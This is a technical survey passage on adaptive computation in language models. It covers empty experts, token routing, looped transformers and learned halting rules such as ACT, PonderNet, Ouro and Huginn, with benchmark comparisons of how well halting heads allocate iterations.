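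The team tested whether varying the number of experts per token helps by comparing two smaller models with the same average compute. One used eight experts for every token and had 6 billion active parameters. The other used an average of eight experts per token, with active parameters ranging from 4.2 to 7.0 billion, and had a consistently lower validation loss.

Meituan has since released two successors. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduces LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters and uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion of them per token. Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token. The website gmagazine reports that zero-computation experts make this number vary from 33 to 56 billion, but Meituan's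 model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives only the 48 billion figure and doesn't mention such experts.

Developers can also add empty experts to a finished model. Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, added experts that return zero instead of their input to Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They trained each altered model to imitate the original, with an extra loss that steered about half of the router's choices to the empty experts. This removed 51% of the expert computation in Qwen and 53% in GLM, and lowered the average score on 11 benchmarks by 0.7 points in both. Some scores fell further, with Qwen dropping from 57.1 to 53.2 on one programming test and GLM from 62.4 to 56.8 on science questions unlike its training data. Both models ran only about 1.2 times as fast as the originals.

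Under a tight budget, some tokens can use several experts while others use none. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) reports that when tokens had 12 choices but could use only two real experts on average, over 60% of them used none. The split was less extreme when the average was higher. MoHGE takes a different approach and uses experts of several sizes. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* notes that this makes the matrix multiplications irregular and the load harder to plan.

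### Which tokens get more compute

Routers in different designs give more compute to similar kinds of tokens. In Mixture-of-Depths, tokens that went through more layers tended to have higher-entropy predictions, although Raposo and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. LongCat-Flash's first layer gives fewer ordinary experts to function words, numbers and punctuation, but the pattern is less clear in its last layer. Mohammed's later gates close further for spaces and punctuation than for characters in the middle of words. In the models that Lv and colleagues altered, tokens with higher entropy used more experts, and code and formulas used fewer than ordinary prose.

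However, a prediction can have high entropy without needing more computation. After "My favourite colour is", many words are plausible, and further processing can't reveal which one the writer chose, whereas "17 × 24 =" has only one right answer, but the model has to work it out. A router that allocates compute by entropy may therefore give more to the colour than to the product.

The results on mathematics fit this concern. LongCat-Flash uses more experts on English text than on mathematical text. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen sent 51.1% of its choices to empty experts on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and 52.5% on the hardest, so harder problems got slightly less compute per token. They attribute this to the training signal, which gives a token more experts when the altered model's prediction differs from the original's, because the imitation loss then outweighs the pressure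 to use empty experts. Nothing in the training data indicated how hard a whole problem was.

Even if routers don't track difficulty in this sense, their choices can be useful. The fairest comparison is with a model that gives every token the same reduced amount of compute. When Lv and colleagues halved the number of experts for all tokens and applied the same training, Qwen scored 73.0 and GLM 70.9, compared with 74.2 and 71.8 with empty experts, so letting the number vary added about one point. Zheng and colleagues likewise got better answers when training controlled only a request's average depth than when it pulled every token towards the target.

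The random control in *Mixture-of-Depths* shows a much larger effect, but it is an easy baseline to beat. A fixed rule, such as sending every eighth token through the layer, would be a harder test for the router because the model could learn to rely on the pattern.

At the opposite extreme, FeatureGate's gates hardly depend on content. When Li and colleagues shuffled its gate values among the tokens of a text, the prediction loss rose by only 0.002 nats. This result may not apply to routers that work under a budget, because FeatureGate's gates never skipped a layer, so training did little to reward identifying which tokens needed one.

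A fixed budget also limits what even a good router can do. AVERT's target applies to each request separately, so layers skipped on an easy problem can't be used on a hard one. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the target for Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to 40% of the layers, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 42.5% to 2.0%, and none of the five other methods they tested on that model did better.

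## Looped layers and learned halting

Early exit and routing leave out some of a model's layers. A looped transformer starts with fewer layers and runs some of them repeatedly, so it can also give a token more depth than its number of stored layers would allow. A typical design has opening layers that run once, a shared group that runs T times, and closing layers that run once before the output matrix. With a opening layers, b shared ones and c closing ones, a token goes through

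a + T × b + c

layers, but the model stores the weights of only a + b + c. One configuration in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) has 1 opening layer, 7 layers that run twice and 1 closing layer. It is as deep as a 16-layer model, but its layers have 163 million parameters instead of 289 million, or 56.3%.

Looping reduces the memory needed to store the weights, but not the arithmetic. In a model with billions of parameters, the processor also has to fetch the shared weights again on each iteration, because they are far too large for its on-chip memory.

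The KV cache doesn't shrink either, unless the iterations share it. The residual stream entering a layer differs between iterations, so the layer computes different keys and values each time. As the machine-learning writer Raschka explains, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, needs as much cache as a model with 44 distinct layers. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache but consistently reduced the gains from looping, so the released version keeps separate entries. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that memory then limited the model on a computer with 32 GiB, and that processing the prompt in chunks allowed a context 2.7 times as long.

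### Learning when to stop

To vary the compute per token, a looped model needs a rule for ending the loop. Alex Graves proposed an influential one, Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), in 2016 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. After each iteration, a small trained layer called a halting head outputs a value between 0 and 1. ACT adds up these values and stops when the sum reaches a threshold just below 1. It then averages the states from all the iterations, weighting each by its halting value, except that the last state gets whatever weight brings the total to 1.

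Graves added a ponder cost to the training loss to discourage extra iterations. It is the sum of the number of iterations and the last iteration's weight, multiplied by a constant the designer chooses. The number of iterations changes only in whole steps and provides no gradient, so training reduces this term by raising the earlier halting values, which lowers the last weight.

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to transformers. It repeats a single layer, up to a maximum number of iterations, and adds up halting values separately for each position. When a position stops, its state stays the same while the others continue, so they can still attend to it.

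PonderNet (Banino and colleagues, 2021) interprets the halting value λ_t as the probability of stopping after iteration t, given that the loop has run that far. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is then

p_t = λ_t × (1 − λ_1) × … × (1 − λ_(t−1))

During training, PonderNet makes a prediction after every iteration and weights its loss by p_t, the probability of stopping at iteration t. Each iteration with a substantial p_t therefore has to produce a usable prediction by itself, while ACT only needs the averaged state to be usable. PonderNet replaces ACT's ponder cost with a penalty on the KL divergence between p and a prior distribution over stopping points, which the designer chooses. The prior is geometric, so the chance of stopping is the same at every iteration the model reaches. If that chance is 0.5, the prior's mean is two iterations.

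Suppose the halting values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the loop has to end after four iterations:

| Iteration | λ | Chance of running | Chance of stopping here (p) | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | none (cap) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |

The mean of this distribution is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.95 iterations, which is how many a system would run on average if it sampled its stopping point from these probabilities, as PonderNet does. But many systems stop when the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, this token runs all four iterations, and with 80% it runs three. Reporting only the mean can therefore understate the compute by more than half.

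ACT would treat the same three values differently. Their sum is 0.9 after the second iteration and exceeds 1 after the third, so the loop would end there with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

### Huginn: random loop counts

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on about 800 billion tokens. Huginn has two opening layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two closing layers, so a token goes through 132 layers at 32 iterations. The loop starts from a random vector, and each iteration receives the current state and the output of the opening layers. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves an estimate step by step and needs the data at every step.

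Huginn has no halting head. During training, each batch ran for a random number of iterations, averaging 32, so the model had to produce usable predictions at many depths. Gradients passed through only the last eight iterations, which limited memory use.

More iterations improved the answers, but with diminishing returns. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the score rose from 49.1% at 4 iterations to 65.1% at 8, 69.5% at 16 and 69.9% at 32. The small gain from the last doubling suggests that many tokens could stop sooner.

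The system stops looping when the KL divergence between predictions from successive iterations falls below a small threshold. This requires no extra training, but each test has to run the closing layers and the output matrix, and there are half as many closing layers as shared ones. The test also shows only that the prediction has stopped changing for now.

Gaps in the KV cache are easier to handle in looped models than in ordinary early-exit models. Every iteration uses the same key and value matrices, so if a token halts early and has no entries for the last iterations, later tokens can read its entries from an earlier one. Geiping and colleagues list cache sharing among the features that recurrent-depth models support without the tuning that standard models need.

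### Ouro: training the gate in two stages

Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and several universities, has a learned exit rule. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models run their whole stack of layers up to four times. After each iteration, an exit gate, or halting head, computes λ_t from the residual stream. The stopping probabilities follow PonderNet's formula, with any remaining probability assigned to the last iteration. A token stops once its cumulative stopping probability reaches a threshold.

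In the first stage, Zhu and colleagues trained the gate together with the rest of the model to minimise

loss = Σ p_t L_t − β H(p)

where L_t is the prediction loss after iteration t, β is a constant, and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Without the entropy term, the probabilities tend to collapse onto the last iteration. Later iterations usually predict better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then get more of the training signal, improve further and attract even more probability. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to using a uniform prior, which has no preference for stopping early, unlike PonderNet's geometric prior.

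In the second stage, they froze the language model and trained only the gate, using the improvement that each iteration brought:

I_t = max(0, L_(t−1) − L_t)

target for continuing = σ(50 × (I_t − 0.005))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If an iteration lowers the loss by 0.1 nats, the target for continuing is 0.99. Zhu and colleagues interpret a target near 0 as a signal to exit, but these constants never produce one. Even with no improvement, the target for continuing is 0.44, so the target for exiting is at most 0.56. If the gate gave an exit probability of 0.56 every time, the cumulative exit probability would be 0.81 after two iterations and 0.92 after three. With a 90% threshold, the model would therefore run three iterations even for a token that gains nothing from the second.

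Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches standard models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In their controlled experiments, looped and standard models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models combined facts better. Matching larger models this way saves parameters but not compute. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that a model that runs 2.6 billion parameters four times should be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion parameters. They apply the same rule to Huginn and get an equivalent of 112 billion parameters at 32 iterations. That is too high because only the shared group of layers repeats, and Geiping and colleagues put the equivalent at 50 billion.

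The exit gate doesn't necessarily save compute. According to Raschka, the version of Ouro released on Hugging Face runs all the configured iterations before selecting which one provides the output.

### Routing tokens through the loop

Mixture-of-Recursions (Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses a router instead of a halting head. In expert-choice routing, one of two versions Raschka describes, the router selects which of the remaining tokens to process at each iteration, and the others leave the loop for good. If three iterations process all, two-thirds and one-third of the tokens respectively, the average token gets two iterations. This lets the designer fix the total compute, but ranking the tokens of a text causes the same problem during generation as in Mixture-of-Depths.

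In token-choice routing, the router assigns each token one, two or three iterations before the loop starts. The assignment doesn't depend on later tokens, but total compute varies with the number of iterations assigned. The router also has to predict how many iterations a token needs using only the token's state before the loop.

Bae and colleagues compared Mixture-of-Recursions with standard transformers at equal training compute. At the smallest size, 135 million parameters, the standard transformer was best. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better, especially with small training budgets. At the largest budget, several designs performed about equally. As with Mixture-of-Depths, some of the advantage may come from training on more text.

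### Looping each layer separately

Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, gave each of 12 layers its own loop, with up to three, five or seven iterations. Their models have about 200 million parameters and trained on 14 billion tokens. The stopping probabilities again follow PonderNet's formula, but the layer's output is an average of the states, as in ACT:

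h_out = Σ p_t h_t

This average includes every iteration, so the layer has to run them all, even those with a small weight. Frey and colleagues therefore use a standard 36-layer model as the equal-compute baseline for their 12-layer model with up to three iterations.

Since looping adds no weights in which to store facts, they also tried adding memory banks. These are tables of learned vectors that a layer reads through attention and that stay fixed after training. Each layer has its own table with 1,024 entries, and all layers share another with 512. A gate controls how much of the retrieved content enters the residual stream. The results for mathematics are in bits per byte, a measure of prediction loss, so lower is better:

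| Model | Common-sense accuracy | Mathematics, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 iterations | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 36 distinct layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 iterations, memory | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 wider layers | 53.5% | 1.761 |

Looped layers did better than distinct layers on mathematics but worse on common sense, and memory closed only part of the gap. Allowing seven iterations instead of three improved the mathematics result by just 1.7%. Frey and colleagues caution that a lower loss on mathematical text doesn't show that the model solves more problems.

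Later layers put more weight on later iterations than early layers did, although training included no ponder cost. The expected number of iterations started to rise only once the model predicted text reasonably well. Extra computation was therefore most useful in the late layers, at least in these small models. In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, the late layers mainly refined the current prediction, but Frey and colleagues trained their models to loop from the start.

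### Released models use a fixed number of iterations

Developers have recently released several larger looped models. Most run the shared layers exactly twice for every token, so looping doesn't give harder tokens more compute.

Nanbeige4.2-3B comes from a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. Its developers chose two passes because more passes brought only marginal gains, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. The base model scored 92.7% on school mathematics problems, up from 85.9% for its predecessor. But it was also trained on more and better data, so this improvement doesn't show how much looping contributed.

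Loopie consists of two mixture-of-experts models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. Each model runs every layer twice in a row, so three layers would run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Gao and colleagues tested the smaller model and found that this order at first did slightly worse than repeating the whole stack but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. They suggest that a layer can function more consistently when its two uses are at similar depths.

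The largest of these models is GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 23 November 2026. It has 750 billion parameters and runs 28 layers twice. Z.ai claims that it is comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but the release contains no benchmark scores for the model itself (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Outsiders can't inspect the weights yet, because Z.ai has promised to publish them only after further safety work.

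According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*, a Turkish news report, GLM-5.4 adjusts the size of the update to each token's state. Both iterations still run, so this doesn't save compute, and neither does FeatureGate. The model also limits KV cache growth by reusing the first iteration's entries for distant tokens and storing new ones only for a window of nearby tokens. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai is still studying how to give harder tasks more iterations. It also reports that GLM-5.4 used 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens on some of Z.ai's own benchmarks, which would offset part of the extra compute from looping.

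Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times "for every token", according to the company's announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *GLM-5.4*.

### Loops against distinct layers

For a given amount of compute, a developer can run a few layers repeatedly or train more distinct ones. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference with 116 training runs. Every model ran 20 layers per token, but the looped ones got 16 of these from a shared group of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times. They fitted the prediction loss to

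loss = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec those that repeat, r the iterations and D the training tokens. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. If φ were 1, repeating a group of layers would be as good as adding distinct ones. If φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. They found φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a group twice is therefore worth about 1.4 groups of distinct layers, at the cost of two.

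At equal training compute, the looped models' loss was higher by 0.03–0.06 nats with two iterations and by 0.09–0.12 with eight. With four iterations, a 410-million-parameter model performed about as well as a standard model with 580 million parameters but took as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

These figures also show how much a halting rule would have to save. In the 410-million-parameter model, about 200 million parameters run once and 210 million run four times. To use no more arithmetic per token than the equally good 580-million-parameter model, it would have to average

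(580 − 200) / 210 = 1.8 iterations

instead of four, without losing any quality. Even then, the saving would apply only when the model is in use and wouldn't recover the extra cost of training.

The exponent depends on how the model is trained and on its architecture. Schwethelm and colleagues found that limiting gradients to the last few iterations, as Huginn does, lowered it to 0.38, while hyper-connections between iterations raised it to 0.65. It may also differ for mixture-of-experts models. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses a formula in which the value of an iteration depends on how sparsely the model uses its experts.

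Prediction loss can hide differences between tasks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared a looped model with a standard one that had 2.7 times as many parameters and used the same compute to generate text. The looped model came within about a point on mathematics and reading comprehension but was further behind on knowledge and common sense. The larger model also took less compute to train. Frey and colleagues likewise found that distinct layers did better on common sense, but they found that looped layers did better on mathematics. So looping's disadvantage seems clearest on tasks that depend on stored knowledge.

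Gao and colleagues claim that Loopie substantially outperforms standard models "trained with the same compute budget", but they matched the time per training step, not the number of operations. Storing fewer layers reduces training memory, which let them process larger batches and use the hardware more efficiently. They used the time saved to train a bigger model. Loopie-20B has 27 layers, each run twice, and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, while the reference model has 48 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They estimate that Loopie's layers do 1.42 times as much work per token as the reference model's.

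This comparison is reasonable for a company that pays for training by the hour, and it doesn't contradict the result of Schwethelm and colleagues, who matched the number of operations. But the model still does the additional arithmetic when it generates text, and the larger training batches don't help there.

### Converting a trained model

Developers can also turn an existing model into a looped one instead of training one from scratch. Simply repeating the layers doesn't work, as Sun and colleagues found with one of Llama 2's middle layers and *Closing the Loop* reports for the whole stack of Qwen3-1.7B. The looped Qwen model worked after developers added one learned number, which controls how much of the token's embedding enters each iteration, and trained the model with a loss that covers the different exits. It did better on most benchmarks than the original model given the same additional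 training, but used more compute per token.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested how accurately 1-billion-parameter models call software functions, comparing models converted to looped form with their unlooped parents after identical fine-tuning. At eight iterations, the looped Llama 3.2 scored 32.9% and its parent 21.4%, while the looped OLMo 2 scored 41.8% and its parent 39.1%. The gains were largest on requests that required several calls to the same function. They were at most two points for both models on requests that required calls to several different functions. The looped models used far more compute than their parents, so these results don't show that loops are better than additional layers.

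Developers disagree about whether conversion is better than training a looped model from the start. Nanbeige's team found that training from scratch "performs significantly better", while Z.ai says that a converted model beats one trained as a loop throughout at equal compute. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) that Z.ai tested conversion on a 30-billion-parameter model and saw a marked improvement with about 10% more total training compute.

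The two findings may differ because the models had different amounts of training. Nanbeige4.2-3B trained on 28 trillion tokens, which gave its layers a long time to adapt to running twice. With less training, a looped model may not improve enough to justify the extra compute of running every layer twice from the first step, while a converted model uses that extra compute only at the end of training.

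## How well halting rules allocate iterations

A halting rule gives some tokens more iterations than others, but this beats a fixed number only if the extra iterations go to tokens that benefit from them. If L_i(n) is the prediction loss of token i after n iterations, the gain from one more is

gain = L_i(n) − L_i(n + 1)

For the same total compute, a good rule gives the next iteration to the token whose loss it would reduce most, which may not be the token with the highest loss. Take two invented examples, the product after "17 × 24 =" and the colour after "My favourite colour is". After one, two and three iterations, the product has losses of 4, 2 and 1, and the colour has losses of 3, 2.9 and 2.9. If the two tokens share four iterations, giving each token two leaves a total loss of 4.9, while giving the product three and the colour one leaves 4.0.

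The simplest baseline for a halting rule gives every token the same number of iterations. Another keeps the counts that the rule chose but shuffles them among the tokens. In the example, shuffling gives the three iterations to the colour half the time, which produces a total loss of 6.9 and brings the average over both cases to 5.45. Shuffled counts are therefore easier to beat than equal ones when each iteration helps less than the one before. A tougher baseline is a separate model trained to run the same, smaller number of iterations for every token.

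### Heads that predict few iterations and run many

*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) uses all three baselines. Wu and colleagues trained looped models at Apple in four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with up to eight iterations per token. They trained some halting heads with a per-step loss like that of PonderNet and Ouro, which weights each iteration's loss by its stopping probability p_t. They trained others with a mixture loss like that of ACT, which scores only the prediction decoded from Σ p_t h_t, the weighted average of the states h_t after each iteration. Both versions also had a penalty, with weight β, for departing from a prior that favours early stopping and has a mean of about three iterations. As a control, they trained models without a head on random numbers of iterations, averaging eight. These random-depth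 models can run any fixed number of iterations.

The mixture-loss heads predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 iterations. But under the usual rule, which stops a token once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations. The heads assigned too much probability to the last iteration. A head that matched the prior exactly would have stopped tokens at the sixth.

Lowering the threshold to 50% reduced the iteration count to about three, but the loss was then 0.14 to 0.21 bits per byte higher than the random-depth model's at the same count. For comparison, the smallest and largest models differ by 0.24 bits per byte. Once the rule saved more than about one iteration, a model without a head did better.

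Wu and colleagues traced the failure to the training loss, which scores only the mixture and never the state after a single iteration. When they ran all eight iterations and decoded only the last state, the loss rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. It did not rise in models trained with the per-step loss.

### Making the early iterations usable

The per-step loss alone didn't make tokens stop early. With a weak prior (β = 0.01), tokens in the 370-million-parameter model ran more than six iterations even when the loop was set to end once 5% of the stopping probability had accumulated. This happened because training mainly improves the iterations that the head already prefers, which reinforces the preference. Ouro's developers countered this feedback with an entropy term.

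Raising β to 0.1 stopped the feedback. The model's loss after one iteration fell from 1.430 to 1.158 bits per byte, while the mixture-loss model barely changed. But at β = 1, the prior was so strong that the 140-million-parameter model stopped nearly every token at the same iteration.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, independently reached a similar diagnosis. A head trained this way determines both when tokens stop and how much training each iteration gets, so either role could cause a poor result. They separated the two roles by training some models with fixed weights for the iterations, the same for every input, and adding a stopping rule afterwards.

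Popescu and colleagues tested mainly on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression and at most six iterations. The fixed-weight models' intermediate states reflected how hard an expression was, and simple rules based on the model's confidence often matched or beat learned gates. They also froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The results suggested that joint training had mainly damaged the intermediate states, and that a more powerful gate would not have helped much.

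### How much of the gain is allocation

With the per-step loss, β = 0.1 and a threshold of 30%, tokens in the models that Wu and colleagues trained ran about three iterations. The loss was 0.020 to 0.025 bits per byte lower than the random-depth model's at the same count. They trained this version only up to 770 million parameters. The smallest size has the fullest set of baselines:

| Model with 140 million parameters | Iterations per token | Loss, bits per byte |
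|---|---|---|
| Per-step, halting rule | 3.1 on average | 1.220 |
| Per-step, equal counts | 3.1 | 1.224 |
| Per-step, shuffled counts | 3.1 on average | 1.228 |
| Random depth, mean of 8 in training | 3.1 | 1.240 |
| Random depth, mean of 4 in training | 3.1 | 1.226 |
| Trained for exactly three | 3 | 1.224 |

Fractional equal counts are interpolated between whole numbers. Choosing which tokens got more iterations lowered the loss by 0.005 compared with giving every token the same number, and by 0.008 compared with shuffling the counts among tokens. Most of the remaining lead over the first random-depth model came from that model performing poorly at three iterations, because only about 4% of its training sequences ran so few. Training a random-depth model with a mean of four iterations cut the lead from 0.020 to 0.006, and most of that 0.006 came from allocation.

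Wu and colleagues conclude that the halting model does not beat one trained for the same number of iterations. But their direct comparison ran the halting model for three iterations on every token, so it did not test how well the halting rule allocates them. With the halting rule on, the published losses at 370 and 770 million parameters are about 0.003 lower than those of the three-iteration models. This difference is too small to show an improvement, because the losses come from separate evaluations and changing the type of GPU alone can shift a result by 0.0045.

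The rule was good at finding easy tokens but, like a router that follows entropy, gave too many iterations to hard tokens that would benefit little from them. In the 770-million-parameter model, Wu and colleagues sorted tokens into fifths by their loss after all eight iterations. The easiest fifth got 2.0 iterations on average and had almost nothing to gain from running more than one. The hardest fifth got the most, 3.2, although running all eight instead of one would lower its loss by only 0.09 nats. The middle fifth got 3.0 and could gain 0.26 nats from the same increase.

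### What remains during generation

When Wu and colleagues generated 32 texts together, each pass continued until the token needing the most iterations was done, which took 4.4 to 4.7 iterations. The random-depth model is better at that depth than at three iterations, so the lead over it shrank to a tie at 140 million parameters and to 0.003 bits per byte at 770 million. The 370-million-parameter model ran about 1.6 times as fast as with eight iterations, and would have run about 2.3 times as fast if tokens hadn't had to wait for each other.

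Dropping stopped tokens from the batch before each iteration made generation slower, because an iteration takes about the same time for a few tokens as for 32. In a looped model, all iterations use the same weights, so a token from another text can take a stopped token's place even if it is at a different iteration. This removes the wait for other tokens to finish without making any token stop sooner. Wu and colleagues didn't test this method, but they cite a 2026 paper by Schwethelm and colleagues that uses it for Ouro and Huginn.

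With a single text, the model doesn't have to wait for the deepest token, but the KV cache lacks entries for the iterations that stopped tokens skipped. Without those entries, the halting model's loss was 0.028 to 0.043 higher than the random-depth model's. When later tokens instead read the entries from the iteration where each token had stopped, as in Huginn, the halting model's loss was 0.019 to 0.022 lower than the random-depth model's, and the reuse took no measurable time. Wu and colleagues can't explain why reuse works so well, since the entries that the skipped iterations would have produced differ from the reused ones by 13 to 26%. Reuse worked less well for Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model, where even at a very low threshold the loss was 0.077 higher than with a complete cache.

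### Estimating the gain before training a head

Wu and colleagues also show how to limit the possible gain in advance. If stopping a token early can't give a better prediction than running every iteration, a halting model can at best match a model trained and run at the maximum. Its lead over the random-depth model at n iterations is then at most

[loss at n − loss at the maximum] + [loss at the maximum − loss of a model trained at the maximum]

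where the first three losses come from the random-depth model. For 370 million parameters and n = 3, this is 0.020 + 0.007, or about 0.03 bits per byte. In a batch of 32, a head that averages three iterations makes each pass run about 4.65. The first term then falls to 0.0055 and the limit to about 0.01.

The speed has a limit too. If the loop accounts for a share f of the full cost, running t of T iterations takes

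(1 − f) + f × t / T

of the full time. With f = 0.79, as in most of these models when generating one text, even a single iteration out of eight is only about 3.2 times as fast.

The gain is small here because the random-depth model loses little when it runs fewer iterations. A model with poor early predictions could gain more, and the limit does not hold if later iterations make some predictions worse.

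### What Ouro's gate gets right

Ouro is a better case for learned halting. Because its released code runs every iteration anyway, one can see what each token would have gained or lost by stopping elsewhere. Wu and colleagues did this for the 2.6-billion-parameter version with a threshold of only 5%, grouping tokens by the iteration that the gate chose:

| Gate's choice | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
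|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In each group beyond the first, the last iteration that the gate allowed lowered the loss by more than 1.1 nats per token. One more iteration, where available, would have lowered it by less than 0.05. The gate used an average of 2.44 iterations per token, and its choices lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte compared with assigning two or three iterations regardless of the token, with the same average.

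That baseline is easy to beat because Ouro was trained to give its best predictions after four iterations. Among the small models, one trained for eight iterations scored 1.858 bits per byte when stopped after three, while one trained to stop after three scored 1.224. An Ouro trained for two or three iterations would probably close much of the gap.

The saving also depends on the threshold. At 5%, the loss was 0.018 bits per byte higher than with all four iterations. At 50%, quality did not drop, but tokens ran 3.55 iterations on average, and a pass over 32 tokens averaged 3.96. At 90%, practically every token ran all four, so a gate that ranks tokens well can still save almost nothing at a cautious threshold.

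### Choosing the threshold can decide the winner

On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simple readouts, such as the model's confidence or how much its prediction had just changed. The gate was competitive, but on some benchmarks a readout gave a better trade-off between accuracy and iterations. They picked each method's threshold on validation questions, and Pagadala investigated how much that choice matters.

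He used the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, making one stopping decision per question. His alternative to the gate was a small trained probe that predicts whether the model's answer will change again. One selection rule took the threshold that saved the most iterations while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on development questions. A stricter rule also required the upper end of the estimated loss, from resampling the questions, to stay within one point. He fixed the thresholds before opening a sealed test set of 8,517 questions, of which 4,750 came from three of the benchmarks used in development:

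| Selection rule | Iterations saved by the probe | Iterations saved by Ouro's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss at most one point | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| Upper bound also at most one point | 23.9% | 18.6% |

The gate did better under the first rule and the probe under the second. The second rule is stricter because it penalises changes to answers even when they cancel out. If stopping early on 1,000 questions makes 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, the measured loss in accuracy is zero, but its upper bound is about 1.6 points. On development data, the probe changed fewer answers than the gate while saving the same amount of compute, which may explain part of the reversal.

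Neither result clearly ranks the gate against the probe. The gate won under the first rule, but five of the six combinations of method and benchmark lost more than the permitted one point on the test questions. Under the second rule, the probe used more of the permitted loss than the gate did. An untrained rule matched the probe, saving 23.8% by stopping when the distribution over answer options hardly changed between iterations. Pagadala calculated all these savings from complete runs and did not measure the time saved.

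The other sealed questions came from two unfamiliar benchmarks. On Social IQa, which contains questions about everyday social situations, the probe saved many iterations by stopping too early. It stopped after two iterations on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell by 3.26 points. Ouro's gate preserved accuracy on the same questions but saved only 2.8% of the iterations.

### When tokens settle in looped models

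*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) measured when the top token stops changing in eight looped models. In six of them (four versions of Ouro, plus Parcae and Rec-OLMo), 76 to 89% of answer tokens had settled at the first iteration. In LoopUS, a converted Qwen3 model, 96% had settled by the second. In Huginn, only a third had settled at the first iteration, and it took 8 to 11 of 16 iterations to reach 90%.

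In the six early-settling models, 73 to 88% of the total change in the output distribution came after the top token had settled. The later iterations mostly widened that token's lead. When Olszowiec and colleagues extended Ouro's runs to six iterations, its gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the top token had settled.

A rule that waits for the scores to stop changing can therefore wait too long. Suppose option A leads B by 2 points and C by 5, and the remaining iterations raise only C, by 4 points. This change is larger than A's smallest lead, but A still wins. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, analysed such cases in Huginn and Ouro on 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. By accounting for which options gained and how far behind each one was, they showed that the answer was safe earlier, by 22 to 34% of the full depth. But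 this calculation needs the final scores, so it can't serve as a halting rule. They also point out that an answer can match the final one and still be wrong.

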